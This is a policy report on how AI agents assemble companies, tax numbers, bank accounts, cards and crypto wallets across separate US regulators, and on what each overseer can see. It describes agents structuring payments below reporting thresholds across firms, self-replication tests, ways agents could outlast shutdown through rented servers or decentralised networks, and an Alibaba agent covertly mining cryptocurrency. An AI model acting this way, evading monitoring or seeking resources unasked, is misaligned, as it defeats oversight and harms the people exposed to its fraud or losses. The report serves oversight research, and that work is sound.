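# Monitoring AI capabilities assembled across separate regulators: lessons from shadow banking

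## AI agents and the regulators whose rules they touch

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts and services, with little human direction. An agent that does business needs roughly what any small firm needs: a company that can sign contracts, a tax number, a bank account or payment card, and perhaps a crypto wallet. These are all lawful and ordinary, and agents have already obtained and combined companies and accounts. In the United States, different authorities oversee them, and each keeps its own records for its own purposes. It is therefore unclear which public body would notice if a dangerous capability came from combining lawful services.

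### What an agent is and how it acts

Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as an agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a practical test. They catalogued 30 widely used products, including only those that could work with minimal oversight, break a broad goal such as "make money" into smaller ones, change things in the outside world rather than just chat, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. In practice, they looked for at least three tool uses without help.

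A tool here is any outside service that the program can operate, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a bank's programming interface. The program is built on a large language model, which by itself only produces text. Software around the model carries out any requests in that text, such as fetching a page or sending a payment, and feeds back the result. The model then produces its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task is over or something stops it. Twenty of the 30 products support the same standard for connecting tools to models, the Model Context Protocol, so adding another service to an agent can take very little work.

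A user may know little about how an AI agent gets a result. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which the human keeps, from solution autonomy, which the human hands over to the agent. The person says what they want, and the agent works out how to get it, adjusts its plan as new information comes in, recruits other AI systems as assistants, and makes payments. The user may therefore never have chosen the particular services that the agent combined.

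Payments show the change most clearly. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe 2026), an International Monetary Fund note, describes a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". A buyer might tell an agent to get the latest book on some topic, whenever it comes out, at the best price, and the agent decides when and where to look. The buyer has given a mandate, with limits, but may never give an instruction for the specific purchase, and under most payment law each payment should be traceable to such an instruction. Some payment companies already let an agent charge a customer's stored card without access to the card number. The agent is then using a human's account, which is rather different from running a company's own account, though the two may look much alike from outside. Davidovic and Tourpe think adoption is still early.

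Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, treats access to money as a tool that makes an AI system's other tools more powerful. An AI system with money can hire people for the things it can't do, buy computing power to copy itself, or advertise to change what people think. There is a small precedent from a 2023 test, in which GPT-4 hired a worker through the errand site Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. Denton also argues that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale in today's economy. That is probably too strong, since a program can break into computers without a bank account, but it holds for the many activities that involve buying something or paying someone.

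### Four sets of rules

Crypto rules exist mainly to keep criminal money out and to keep token issuers financially sound. The US Treasury (2026) describes its aim as countering illicit finance, such as money laundering and sanctions evasion. The GENIUS Act of 2025 adds requirements for companies that issue stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. A firm that moves other people's money generally needs a licence in each state where it operates and registration with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, a law firm's briefing, points out that legislators built these rules around human intermediaries who control funds for others. A self-custodied wallet has no such intermediary because its user holds the keys.

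The card networks differ from the other regulators here because their rulebooks are private. Visa and Mastercard bind banks by contract, and the banks in turn bind merchants. The rules determine who may accept cards, who bears fraud losses and how a cardholder can reverse a charge, all to keep shoppers and shops willing to use cards. Agents already strain these rules a little. The consultancy KPMG expects pressure on chargebacks, as these reversals are known, when customers dispute payments that their own agents authorised. Because a network isn't a public body, its noticing something alarming would only partly answer the opening question.

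Tax authorities collect revenue. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives a business an Employer Identification Number (EIN) so that staff can match returns and payments to the right taxpayer. What the business does matters to the IRS insofar as it changes how much the business owes.

When a state registers a corporation, it creates a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, see this as a useful precedent for groups of AI agents, because the law can hold a firm liable as one entity without sorting out which employee did what. But because the company itself is the legal party, those who deal with it often don't need to know who, or what, is running it.

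Nobody designed these four systems to measure what an AI can do, and testing language models is not a tax office's job. The closest thing in finance is the guidance that bank supervisors issue on "model risk", the ways in which the mathematical models a bank relies on can go wrong. Regulators revised it in April 2026, and according to Cognitive World's *Agentic AI Fails in the Layer SR 26-2 Left to You*, they excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) likewise finds that the main US supervisory framework for models does not cover the agents now entering consumer finance. Guidance of this kind also concerns the models that banks use, so it was never a way to examine an agent that comes to a bank as a customer.

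### Perimeters, silos and assembled capability

Two terms from financial regulation help describe how something can escape oversight by all these authorities. The first is the regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary between the firms or activities a regulator covers and those it does not. *Fenceposts Without a Fence* (Di Lucido, Tabor and Zhang, 2023) describes the perimeter around US banking as a combination of permission and restriction. A charter gives a company the right to do banking, and conditions on the charter limit how the company may behave. A company that does neither banking nor anything else on a regulator's list is outside the perimeter.

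A regulatory silo is a regulator's own domain, with its own law, data and mission, whose information rarely reaches other regulators. Consumer Federation of America's *Follow the Money* (2026) describes how information is divided among regulators when criminals trick people into sending money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission have the victims' complaints, but the victims don't know which bank received the funds. Bank supervisors know which banks have weak controls. FinCEN holds the suspicious activity reports, which financial firms must file confidentially about transactions they suspect. The evidence that one bank is handling the proceeds of a wave of scams may therefore already exist, scattered across several agencies. The federation is an advocacy group that wants these agencies to share more, but its case depends on a fairly straightforward description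 of where the information goes.

An agent could fall into a gap in the perimeter, where nobody is looking, and also be split across silos, where several bodies each see a different piece. For example, it could hold a self-custodied wallet that nobody supervises, while its company, EIN and card account appear in three unconnected sets of records. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) concludes that no single "regulatory lens" is enough for a payment agent that uses stablecoins, outside models and cloud tools. In a June 2026 letter published by his office, Senator Mark Warner asked how the Treasury was working with the banking agencies, the government's cybersecurity and standards bodies and the intelligence community on risks to the financial sector from advanced AI models and their agentic capabilities. His list did not include the card networks or the state offices that register companies.

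Regulators might miss an *assembled capability*, which is something that an agent or group of agents can do only by combining facilities obtained from several separate services. Tomašev and colleagues give a harmless example in which one agent takes on a financial analysis. It has a second agent search for news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth run code to find trends, and then it writes up the result. The group can do financial analysis, though no single member can. They are interested in whether general intelligence could arise this way from many limited agents. The term also covers more mundane cases, in which a part contributes legal status or purchasing power instead of skill. For example, an agent could lease property by combining a company, which can sign the lease, with a wallet, which holds the money to pay for it.

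Most assembled capabilities, such as small businesses, are harmless. The worry is about unusual combinations. For example, an agent could hire people through a company, without any of them knowing what the others are doing, and pay for the computers that keep it running, while each contract might be unremarkable on its own.

### Seeing, recognising and judging

"Notice" can mean three things, and an authority can do one without the others. *Seeing* means having the transaction, filing or account somewhere in its records. *Recognising* means knowing that an AI agent is behind it. *Judging* means working out that it is part of a dangerous whole.

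Denton recounts how a Washington Post journalist found that Operator, an OpenAI agent, had spent $31 on a dozen eggs without first asking for confirmation. The shop and the card company presumably saw the order, but it is unclear whether either could tell that software had placed it. The order also gave them nothing to judge except the price.

The Agent Index has the best figures on whether AI agents can be recognised. Staufer and colleagues found no documented policy for 21 of the 30 products of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI. Seven products published stable technical details that websites could use to verify their traffic, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a local or home connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could check where they came from. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack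 basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer concludes that people who run websites can no longer tell human visitors from legitimate agents or from bots that copy content.

These figures run to the end of 2025 and rely on what companies had made public or told the researchers, so a product with no documented disclosure might still disclose. They also concern web traffic, and a bank has other evidence. But that evidence is weaker for agents, because, as Davidovic and Tourpe explain, identity checks are designed for a human who approves each payment, and fraud models detect human patterns of behaviour. Visa and Mastercard are now building ways to register agents and tell them apart from malicious bots, which should help with agents whose operators want to register but less with those whose operators would rather stay unnoticed.

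A regulator may know that an AI agent made a payment without knowing which agent it was or who is accountable for it. An agent identifier, a credential that links an agent's actions to the agent and to the person or firm responsible, would provide this information. Many regulators lack even overall data on how much AI is in use. PYMNTS reports that in a 2026 survey of 130 central banks and regulators, only 24% collected data on AI adoption in their industry, and 43% had no plans to start within two years.

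Judging what agents can do is harder still, and more data would only partly help. Testing can show what a single AI system can do, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that there may be no clear moment when a group of agents gains a new capability, and that it might go unrecognised for a while. They suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical study of populations of agents, describes a model in which an operator can tip a group into coordinated behaviour just by improving how the agents pass messages and tasks around. No individual agent changes, so tests of individual agents would miss the change in the group. This is only a result about a model, and Tomašev and colleagues say their own proposals are for a future large-scale network of agents, not today's. Still,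 something similar seems true of accounts and companies, since a test of an agent without a bank account is weak evidence about what it can do with one.

The knowledge needed for judging is also scattered. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while users know their own plans but may not know about the failures. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect the same problem across whole markets of agents, because with so many different owners, perhaps nobody has access to the state of the entire system.

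Suppose a company run by an AI agent forms in March, gets an EIN in April, and by June is exchanging stablecoins for dollars and spending them by card on cloud computing. The state registry has the formation papers, the IRS has the EIN application, the crypto exchange has records of the conversions, and the card issuer has the bills. Each sees part of the activity, but to recognise the agent it would have to find out that software was making the decisions. To judge the situation, someone would need most of these records together and a decent idea of what the agent could do with that much computing power. The laboratory that built the underlying model might have that idea but might never see any of the records.

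### Why shadow banking comes to mind

Shadow banking is a natural comparison because it also involved a familiar function performed where the rules for it did not apply. *Shadow Banking and Securities Law* (Rauterberg and Zhang, 2025) defines shadow banks as institutions that function like banks but fall outside banking regulation, and describes them as central to the 2008 financial crisis. Officials now tend to use the broader term "nonbank financial intermediation". The pattern has continued since the crisis. *Finance Changed, Risks Didn't* (Yao Zeng, IMF, 2025) gives the example of bond funds that let investors withdraw money daily, much as a bank would, while holding bonds that are hard to sell quickly. These funds have no deposit insurance or access to the central bank. Each piece of such a system can be lawful, and each supervisor competent, while the risk lies in how the pieces fit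 together. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, drew a related parallel for AI in remarks that Brookings quotes, warning that in a competitive race "risks grow undetected or unaddressed until there is an eventual reckoning". But Hsu's precedents were derivatives and financial engineering before 2008, and crypto before its 2022 crash, and his concern was a rush to innovate in finance. An AI agent that acquires a company under one regulator and a wallet under another poses a different problem, even if the people responsible for noticing it are in a similar position.

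## How an AI agent acquires a company, a tax number, an account and a wallet

In May 2026 two companies announced that AI agents could now set up most of a small business. ClawBank, a crypto project, said on 1 May that its agent, Manfred, had formed its own company. On 28 May Meow, which offers online banking services to businesses, made something similar available to any customer's agent. Both companies had a product to sell, and almost everything publicly known about the two cases comes from them, so this section identifies who carried out each step and who reported it.

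### Manfred's company in Ohio

ClawBank supplies AI agents with companies, bank accounts and wallets. According to JBizNews, ClawBank said in a post on X that an agent called Manfred had registered an Ohio company, Aineko LLC, without anyone directly telling it to. Nijkerk (2026) adds in CoinDesk's newsletter *The Protocol* that Manfred applied to the IRS for a tax number (EIN) and has a crypto wallet and a federally insured US bank account. Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, told CoinDesk that Manfred could already deal in more than 30 cryptocurrencies and convert them to dollars in its account and back. The trading feature that Manfred was built for wasn't ready yet.

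The company is the easiest part to believe, because a state registration leaves a record and ClawBank pointed to Ohio's. That record shows that a company exists, but not whether a program or a person filled in the form.

The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require almost every applicant for a tax number to name a "responsible party", a natural person who ultimately owns or controls the business. So Manfred's application names a human, unless somebody gave the IRS false information. The statement that CoinDesk printed doesn't identify that person. Two blogs, neither of them strong evidence, describe the human's role differently. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) says that no human signed the founding documents or typed the answers into the IRS website, while Rentier Digital says that Conder signed as the company's legal guarantor. These accounts could both be true, because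 an agent can fill in a form that names a person, and a guarantee can be a separate document.

It is less clear who held the bank account. According to JBizNews, a manifesto published under Manfred's name claimed a bank account before the Ohio registration. If that order is right, the account cannot originally have belonged to Aineko LLC, which didn't yet exist, and was presumably in the name of a person or another company. The wallet is easier to explain because any program can create one, though Nijkerk doesn't say who holds its keys.

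The boldest claim is that the whole thing was Manfred's idea. Da Costa's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes a post on the agent's X account that reads, "I do not need permission to exist. I am the precedent." But ClawBank built the agent, modelled its persona on a character from a science fiction novel and had a service for forming companies. The same post, dated 1 May, announced that customers' agents could now form companies too. An agent in that position might well form a company without a direct instruction and still be doing roughly what its makers had set it up to do.

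ClawBank's next announcement shows more clearly how much the humans decide. Unchained reports that in July the firm said two of its incorporated agents had negotiated and signed a contract with each other. Conder had given them one goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. The agents settled on a logo and worked out the scope, price and deadline themselves. In Reed and colleagues' terms, the human set the goal and left the solution to the agents. Something similar probably happened with Manfred.

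### Meow's one-conversation business

Meow makes a more modest claim and documents it better. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Meow's chief executive, Arvanaghi (2026), announced that a customer's agent could form a company in any US state, open a checking account, issue a card and send an invoice, all in one conversation. The customer can use Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or the coding tool Cursor. Meow isn't a bank, and a partner, Grasshopper Bank, provides the accounts.

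Ten days later, *Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford, 2026), also written for Meow, described doing this with a new Delaware company. The work was divided as follows.

| Part | What the agent did | What the human did |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Filed the formation papers with Delaware | Chose the type of company, the state and the name |
| Tax number | Sent the application to the IRS | Named the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns the company |
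| Bank account | Prepared and submitted the application | Passed an identity check by phone, with a driving licence, a Social Security number and a selfie; answered questions about the source of the money |
| Card | Issued a virtual card with a $5,000 monthly cap | Saved the card details |
| First invoice | Drew it up and sent it | Supplied the customer, the amount and the description |

In Crawford's account, the invoice and the questions about money needed a human's answers, although Crawford calls the identity check the only step that needed a human. *How to Open a Business Bank Account with an AI Agent* (Arvanaghi, 2026), an earlier tutorial for companies that already exist, lists more steps for the human, who provides photo identification, gives details of anyone who owns at least a quarter of the business, and accepts the legal agreements in a browser. The partner bank then reviews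 the application, and Crawford says that unusual ownership can lead to a closer look.

So a bank knows who is behind a Meow account, at least on the day it opens. What the agent can do after that depends on the account's settings. Crawford (2026) explains in *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* that by default an agent can only request a payment, which a human then approves. The customer can also allow the agent to make transfers and spend on cards, and can set the caps. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* reports that customers can choose higher limits and fewer approval steps. Two accounts with similar account-opening records could therefore differ greatly in how much a human decides.

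All of this is Meow's description of its own product, and it isn't entirely consistent. Arvanaghi writes in the launch post that the model never receives the account number, but the number appears in the chat in Crawford's walkthrough. The discrepancy is small, but it concerns a safeguard that Meow advertises. Outside coverage doesn't settle it, because reports such as the Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* rely on the company's launch materials.

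The number of companies may matter more than how autonomous the agents are. Arvanaghi suggests that every agent could have its own company, every company its own account and every account its own card, partly so that problems in one project don't spread to the others. This is sensible for a cautious business owner, but one person's agents could then appear in official records as many small, unrelated firms.

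### Why the parts are worth more together

Each part makes up for something the others lack. A company provides legal standing, but it can't do much without money. A bank account and a card let it pay the great majority of suppliers, who want dollars, though the bank can refuse a payment or freeze the account. A self-custodied wallet can send and receive money without a bank's consent, but few landlords accept crypto. An agent with all of these can earn money in one form and spend it in another, as Conder says Manfred can.

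Nathan McCauley, who runs the crypto bank Anchorage Digital, makes a commercial version of this argument in The Block's *Anchorage CEO says AI agents need bank accounts for 'The Jetsons'-like future* (2026). He says that agents will need access to cash, cards and crypto together to carry out transactions. Anchorage sells a platform that provides this, so he has a commercial interest in the forecast, but other firms are also combining these services. According to the payments company Stripe, Meow uses Stripe's services to offer bank accounts, cards and stablecoins on one platform. Meow's customers still deal in stablecoins through companies that could intervene, unlike users of self-custodied wallets.

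Having one of these parts also helps an agent get others. Meow's system holds the bank application until the EIN arrives and, according to its tutorial, Meow asks an existing business for the IRS letter and the articles of incorporation. The bank's evidence therefore includes the state's acceptance of the company and the IRS's letter, although neither office meant to vouch for the person or AI agent that would run the business.

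An agent can use almost any of these routes to get computing power. It can rent servers with a card, pay for them from a wallet if the supplier accepts crypto, or sign a longer contract through its company. Unlike most business purchases, computing power lets an agent do more of everything else. To the bank, the payments look like an ordinary software firm's cloud bill.

### General capability from a group of agents

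Tomašev and colleagues' *patchwork hypothesis* is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any task humans routinely do, may appear first in a group of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI would arrive as a single system from a single developer, who could test it before release.

The argument is mostly economic. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. Over time this produces a market of specialists with different skills and access to different tools. If agents can find one another and exchange work, each task can go to the agent that does it best, and the group can overcome the limits of any one member, such as how much text a model can take in at once. Shared technical standards make these exchanges cheap. The change could be gradual,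 or it could come suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for dividing up the work. The patchwork could also include humans. If agents set the goals and hire people only for narrow or physical tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

Money matters because agents may buy the skills they lack. Even a trivial case, the sale of a logo between two ClawBank agents, involved two legal entities and a signed contract.

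Nobody has shown that a patchwork AGI exists or is close, and one premise of the idea is out of date. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could manage software tasks that would take a human less than three hours. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in November 2026 that public models now reach up to 27 hours. The more a single model can do, the less anyone needs a patchwork of specialists to get general intelligence. Price is still a reason to use specialists where they cost less, and greater skill doesn't give a model a bank account. A financial regulator would also have reason to worry about assembled capabilities far short of general intelligence.

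Tomašev and colleagues propose nearly the reverse of what ClawBank and Meow are building. They would keep markets of agents separate from the real financial system, with a human check on anything that passes between the two. They would also give each agent, including agents created by other agents, an identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. Meow does verify the owner and asks for human approval by default, but it connects agents directly to the ordinary banking system. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that human checks may fail once there are too many transactions for anyone to read.

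### What crypto adds

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that crypto opens routes to harm that ordinary money does not. A bank can freeze an account and often reverse a mistaken payment. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so usually no single company can do either. Its accounts are identified by strings of characters rather than names. It can also hold smart contracts, which are programs that keep and pay out crypto automatically and usually can't be altered once they are running.

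In one example, a person tells an agent to increase their crypto holdings however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The person never asked for a fraud and may not know about it. Even if someone finds the agent and stops it, the contract keeps taking money from new victims.

This story is hypothetical, but Marino and Juels also list three real mishaps. An agent named Lobstar Wilde mistakenly sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into handing over $100,000 in crypto. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to.

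The Alibaba case is the most worrying of the three, although it may have involved the least money. Money is useful for almost any goal, so an agent may start to seek it even without instructions to do so. AI safety researchers have long predicted this, and call such a sub-goal *instrumental*. The other two cases are ordinary error and theft, made worse because there was no bank to contact afterwards.

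Crypto is still subject to some controls, however. Anyone can read the transactions on most blockchains, even without knowing who made them. Exchanges that swap crypto for dollars generally have to identify their customers, and the issuers of some stablecoins can freeze tokens. Marino and Juels reply that users can often avoid these controls, for example by choosing lax providers, and criminals do. But an agent that also has a company and a bank account is both more capable and easier to trace than one that operates entirely on a blockchain. When Manfred turns crypto into dollars in an insured account, it can use the ordinary economy, but it also links its wallet to an account that some human presumably had to open.

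Marino and Juels also argue that access to crypto alone should count as a dangerous capability, the term AI developers use for abilities suggesting a model could do great harm. That seems too broad, since creating an empty wallet is about as easy as creating an email address. What the wallet holds and what else the agent can access matter more.

### Tests of whether models can acquire resources

AI developers and government institutes test whether models can obtain money and computers. They are mainly concerned about self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto new machines and keeps the copies running. This takes money because someone has to pay for the machines. Marino and Juels note that some of these tests have included setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

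The UK AI Security Institute published a set of such tests, RepliBench, in 2025. RepliBench divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying out the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), getting the copy to run on new computers, and staying there for a long time. The institute tried its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, on five leading models. In 15 of the families, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true in only 9 families. The models could rent servers from cloud companies, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

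Those models are now well over a year old, and METR's figures suggest that much has changed since, so their failures are poor evidence of what today's agents would fail at. It is still informative that identity checks stopped them, because Crawford used a phone to complete one for the agent. Testing a model alone therefore measures what it can do without help that a willing customer can give in a few minutes. RepliBench also scores the components separately, but a model that passes every one might still fail to combine them, and a model that fails one might find a person to do it.

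### How autonomous, and how dangerous?

One reason to be unimpressed by all this is that a person or company still legally holds everything the agent appears to acquire. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) explains that an AI agent has no legal personhood, so it cannot own assets or be sued. A court would treat Manfred's bank account as belonging to some other person or company, which is responsible for what happens.

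This is correct, and it answers much of the talk about agents as independent economic beings. But it only settles whom to sue, and monitoring is supposed to work before there are grounds for a lawsuit. The human who passed the identity check may not know what the agent is doing six months later. One human can also be behind many companies. The IRS issues at most one EIN per responsible party per day, which would still allow several hundred a year.

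The law may also change, though it isn't clear in which direction. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), the founder of Norm Ai and Delaware's Secretary of State, propose a legal form for companies that AI agents run. They start from an argument Nay co-wrote in 2023, that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an agent from operating a company with no human in charge. According to Rentier Digital, Ohio is working on a law that would deny AI systems legal personhood. Such a law would not affect arrangements like Meow's, because there the company is the legal person and a human owns it.

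A second reason for calm is that whoever operates the server can switch it off, which stops the agent however much crypto it has. Many agents also depend on an AI company's computers. If an agent runs on Claude or ChatGPT, Anthropic or OpenAI can stop it by closing the account. These controls are probably enough to stop a system like Manfred, since nothing in the public accounts suggests that it could keep running without its makers.

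But the operator has to know there is a reason to stop the agent and has to want to stop it, and an operator who profits from the agent may not look very hard for a reason. Switching off the agent also doesn't cancel the contracts its company has signed or halt a smart contract it has launched. Tomašev and colleagues point out that if the agent has passed work to other agents, someone must find and stop those as well. No developer can cut off a model with downloadable weights, and an agent with money could rent a second server to run one. Marino and Juels describe services that run agents across decentralised networks, where there may be no single machine to switch off. Switching off the agent therefore works well for ending a careless experiment, but much less well when the operator wants the agent to keep running.

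Nobody seems to have documented serious harm from an agent that combined a company, a tax number, a bank account and a wallet, and ClawBank's best-known deal is for a logo. Lobstar Wilde, AIxbt and Alibaba's agent caused trouble without a company, but none of them caused a disaster. This is a reason not to build an expensive new bureaucracy based on Manfred's press coverage.

For now, the lack of known cases is decent evidence that large, obvious disasters haven't happened, but rather weak evidence about anything smaller. The services are new (Meow's is about six months old), and no one is in a position to look for cases. A harmful combination might also show up only as an unpaid invoice and a suspicious transfer, both under a human's name, which officials would record as a bad debt and a possible fraud.

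## What overseers of crypto and card payments can see

Suppose an AI agent buys $900 of cloud computing for a small company it runs. The agent can pay with stablecoins or a card, and each leaves records with different organisations. Davidovic and Tourpe split an agent's payment into three layers: intent, where the agent works out what to buy; authorisation, where fixed rules determine whether the payment may go ahead; and settlement, where the money moves. Exchanges, banks and card networks mostly keep records of authorisation and settlement. Anyone judging whether the purchase was part of something dangerous would need to know the reason for it, which stays in the intent layer with the agent's user or the firm that hosts the agent.

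### Paying with stablecoins

Suppose the company buys $900 of stablecoins on a crypto exchange, withdraws them to a self-custodied wallet that the agent controls, and pays the cloud supplier from there. The exchange records the purchase in its own books, but the withdrawal and the payment are recorded on the blockchain. Each blockchain entry shows the sending and receiving addresses, the token, the amount and the time. Because the blockchain is public, an overseer can in this respect see more than with a bank account.

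A blockchain entry doesn't name the parties or describe what the money bought, and it looks the same whether a person or a program signed it. Analytics firms such as Chainalysis try to identify the parties by grouping addresses that seem to have a single owner, then linking one address in the group to a known exchange or criminal. It is harder to tell whether an AI agent controls an address. Payments throughout the night would suggest software, but not necessarily an AI agent, since traders have used simple bots for years.

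The exchange is therefore the most reliable source for the name, because it records who opened the account, where the dollars came from and which address received the stablecoins. An investigator with those records could link the company to the agent's wallet and follow the $900 to the supplier. The link would be weaker if the agent had first passed the money through a dozen new wallets, which cost almost nothing to create.

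### What the Bank Secrecy Act requires

The exchange has these records largely because the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires financial firms to identify customers, keep records and report to FinCEN. Exchanges generally come under the rules for "money services businesses", which differ somewhat from those for banks.

| Duty | What triggers it | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | A new bank account, whatever the amount | Collects and verifies a name, address and identification number (for a company, usually its EIN), plus a date of birth for a person |
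| Suspicious activity report | Suspicious transactions of at least $5,000 at a bank, or $2,000 at a money services business | Reports confidentially to FinCEN, normally within 30 days |
| Currency transaction report | More than $10,000 in cash in one day | Reports to FinCEN within 15 days |
| "Travel rule" | A transfer of $3,000 or more | Passes the sender's name, address and account details to the next financial firm |

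When a company opens an account, a bank must generally also identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company and one person who controls it. Federal rules for money services businesses don't include this duty, but crypto exchanges must have written procedures for verifying customers, and the large ones ask companies for similar details.

Currency transaction reports are automatic, but they cover only notes and coins. No stablecoin or card payment triggers one, however large, so an agent that does all its business online may never appear in these reports. FinCEN then relies on suspicious activity reports, which require the firm's staff or software to notice something odd first. The grounds for reporting are fairly broad and include transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose or are unusual for the customer. Some strange behaviour by agents would qualify, but a software company's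 $900 cloud bill would not. That amount is also below both thresholds, although a firm must add related payments together and may report smaller ones voluntarily.

Agents could also exploit the thresholds deliberately. *SoK*, a survey of security in agentic commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack in which agents negotiate a series of payments that each stay below a reporting limit. It lists this among the slower attacks, which are often harder to detect because the harm builds up over days or weeks and monitoring over that timescale is still immature. A competent compliance team might well spot the pattern if all the payments went through one firm, but if the agents spread them evenly over five firms, each team would see only a fifth of the payments.

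Mao and colleagues also ask who the customer is when an agent pays. With an ordinary exchange account, the customer is the person or company that holds the account. With an agent, it could be the person who deployed the agent, the company that built the model or the developer of the software around it. Mao and colleagues propose that whoever deploys an agent should prove their identity, that the operator of the platform should monitor transactions, and that the agent should count as a process with no regulatory status of its own. They also suggest that agents transacting at scale could amount to unregistered money services businesses. That seems unlikely for an agent that only buys things for its own company, because FinCEN's 2019 guidance on crypto exempts people who spend their own crypto on goods and services. The operator of an agent that moves money for other people might well need to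 register.

A bank that suspects an agent can say so in the written part of its report. FinCEN could make such reports easier to find by asking banks to include a key term that analysts can search for, as it did in a 2024 alert about deepfakes (AI-generated fake images, video and audio). This would take little effort, but it would identify only agents that a bank had already recognised and thought suspicious.

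### When both sides hold their own keys

Suppose a customer pays the agent's company in stablecoins, sent directly to the agent's wallet, and the cloud supplier also accepts stablecoins in its own wallet. No exchange handles these payments, so no firm identifies anyone, files a report or passes on a name. An overseer has only the public ledger and perhaps the help of the stablecoin's issuer.

A stablecoin issuer can often freeze tokens at an address, but it may not know whose address it is. It knows the customers who buy stablecoins from it or redeem them for dollars, but these are mostly exchanges and other large firms, and everyone else gets stablecoins from other holders.

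The GENIUS Act makes approved stablecoin issuers financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act. They must identify their account holders, report suspicious transactions and have the technical means to freeze tokens when the law requires it. The Act became law in July 2025 and gave regulators a year to write the detailed rules. The first proposals came out that December. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, or 120 days after the main regulators issue final rules if that is earlier, so issuers now have about six weeks at most. Exchanges and similar firms have until July 2028 to stop offering Americans stablecoins from unapproved issuers. Even after all these rules take effect, an issuer will not have to identify someone without an account who received its stablecoins from somebody else.

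The European Union has stricter rules than the United States for transfers between crypto firms and self-custodied wallets. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to stablecoin issuers since June 2024 and to exchanges and other crypto firms since December 2024, with a transitional period for existing firms that ran until July 2026. A companion regulation requires crypto firms to pass on the names of the sender and recipient for every transfer, with no minimum amount. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-custodied wallet, the firm must also assess whether the customer controls that wallet. An exchange in Paris might therefore know that the agent's wallet belongs to the company, while an exchange in Ohio might know only that money went there. But the EU rules, too, apply only when a crypto firm is involved, so they don't cover direct transfers between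 two self-custodied wallets.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, takes much the same approach. Under its 2021 guidance, the standards place duties on intermediaries, so direct transfers between users are mostly outside them. National governments can go further if they think the risk is high. Mao and colleagues read the guidance as making the operator of an agent platform responsible for checking all the agents on it. Their reading is plausible for a platform that holds its customers' crypto, but the guidance excludes people who only supply software, so it probably doesn't cover a free program that anyone can download to give an agent a wallet.

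The United States has also considered going further. In December 2020 FinCEN proposed requiring banks and exchanges to report transfers of more than $10,000 between their customers and self-custodied wallets, and to keep records of those above $3,000. Crypto companies objected strongly, and five years later FinCEN had not adopted the rule. The rule would have applied only to transfers with a firm at one end, so it would not have covered the payment described here.

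### Paying by card

If the company pays by card instead, the payment always passes through other firms. The cloud supplier, as the merchant, sends the card details to its own bank (the acquirer), which passes a request through Visa or Mastercard to the bank that provided the card (the issuer). The issuer approves or refuses the payment, and the answer comes back the same way a second or two later.

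Each of the four knows something different:

- The merchant knows most about the purchase itself, such as which servers the company rented, for how long and from what internet address it logged in.
- The acquirer knows the merchant, having checked it before taking it on, and sees the totals of its card sales.
- The issuer knows who the cardholder is and where they spend. For each payment it typically gets the merchant's name, a code for the type of business, the amount and the time.
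- The network handles payments between thousands of banks and so has the widest view. But it works with card numbers, and generally doesn't know which human owns the company behind one.

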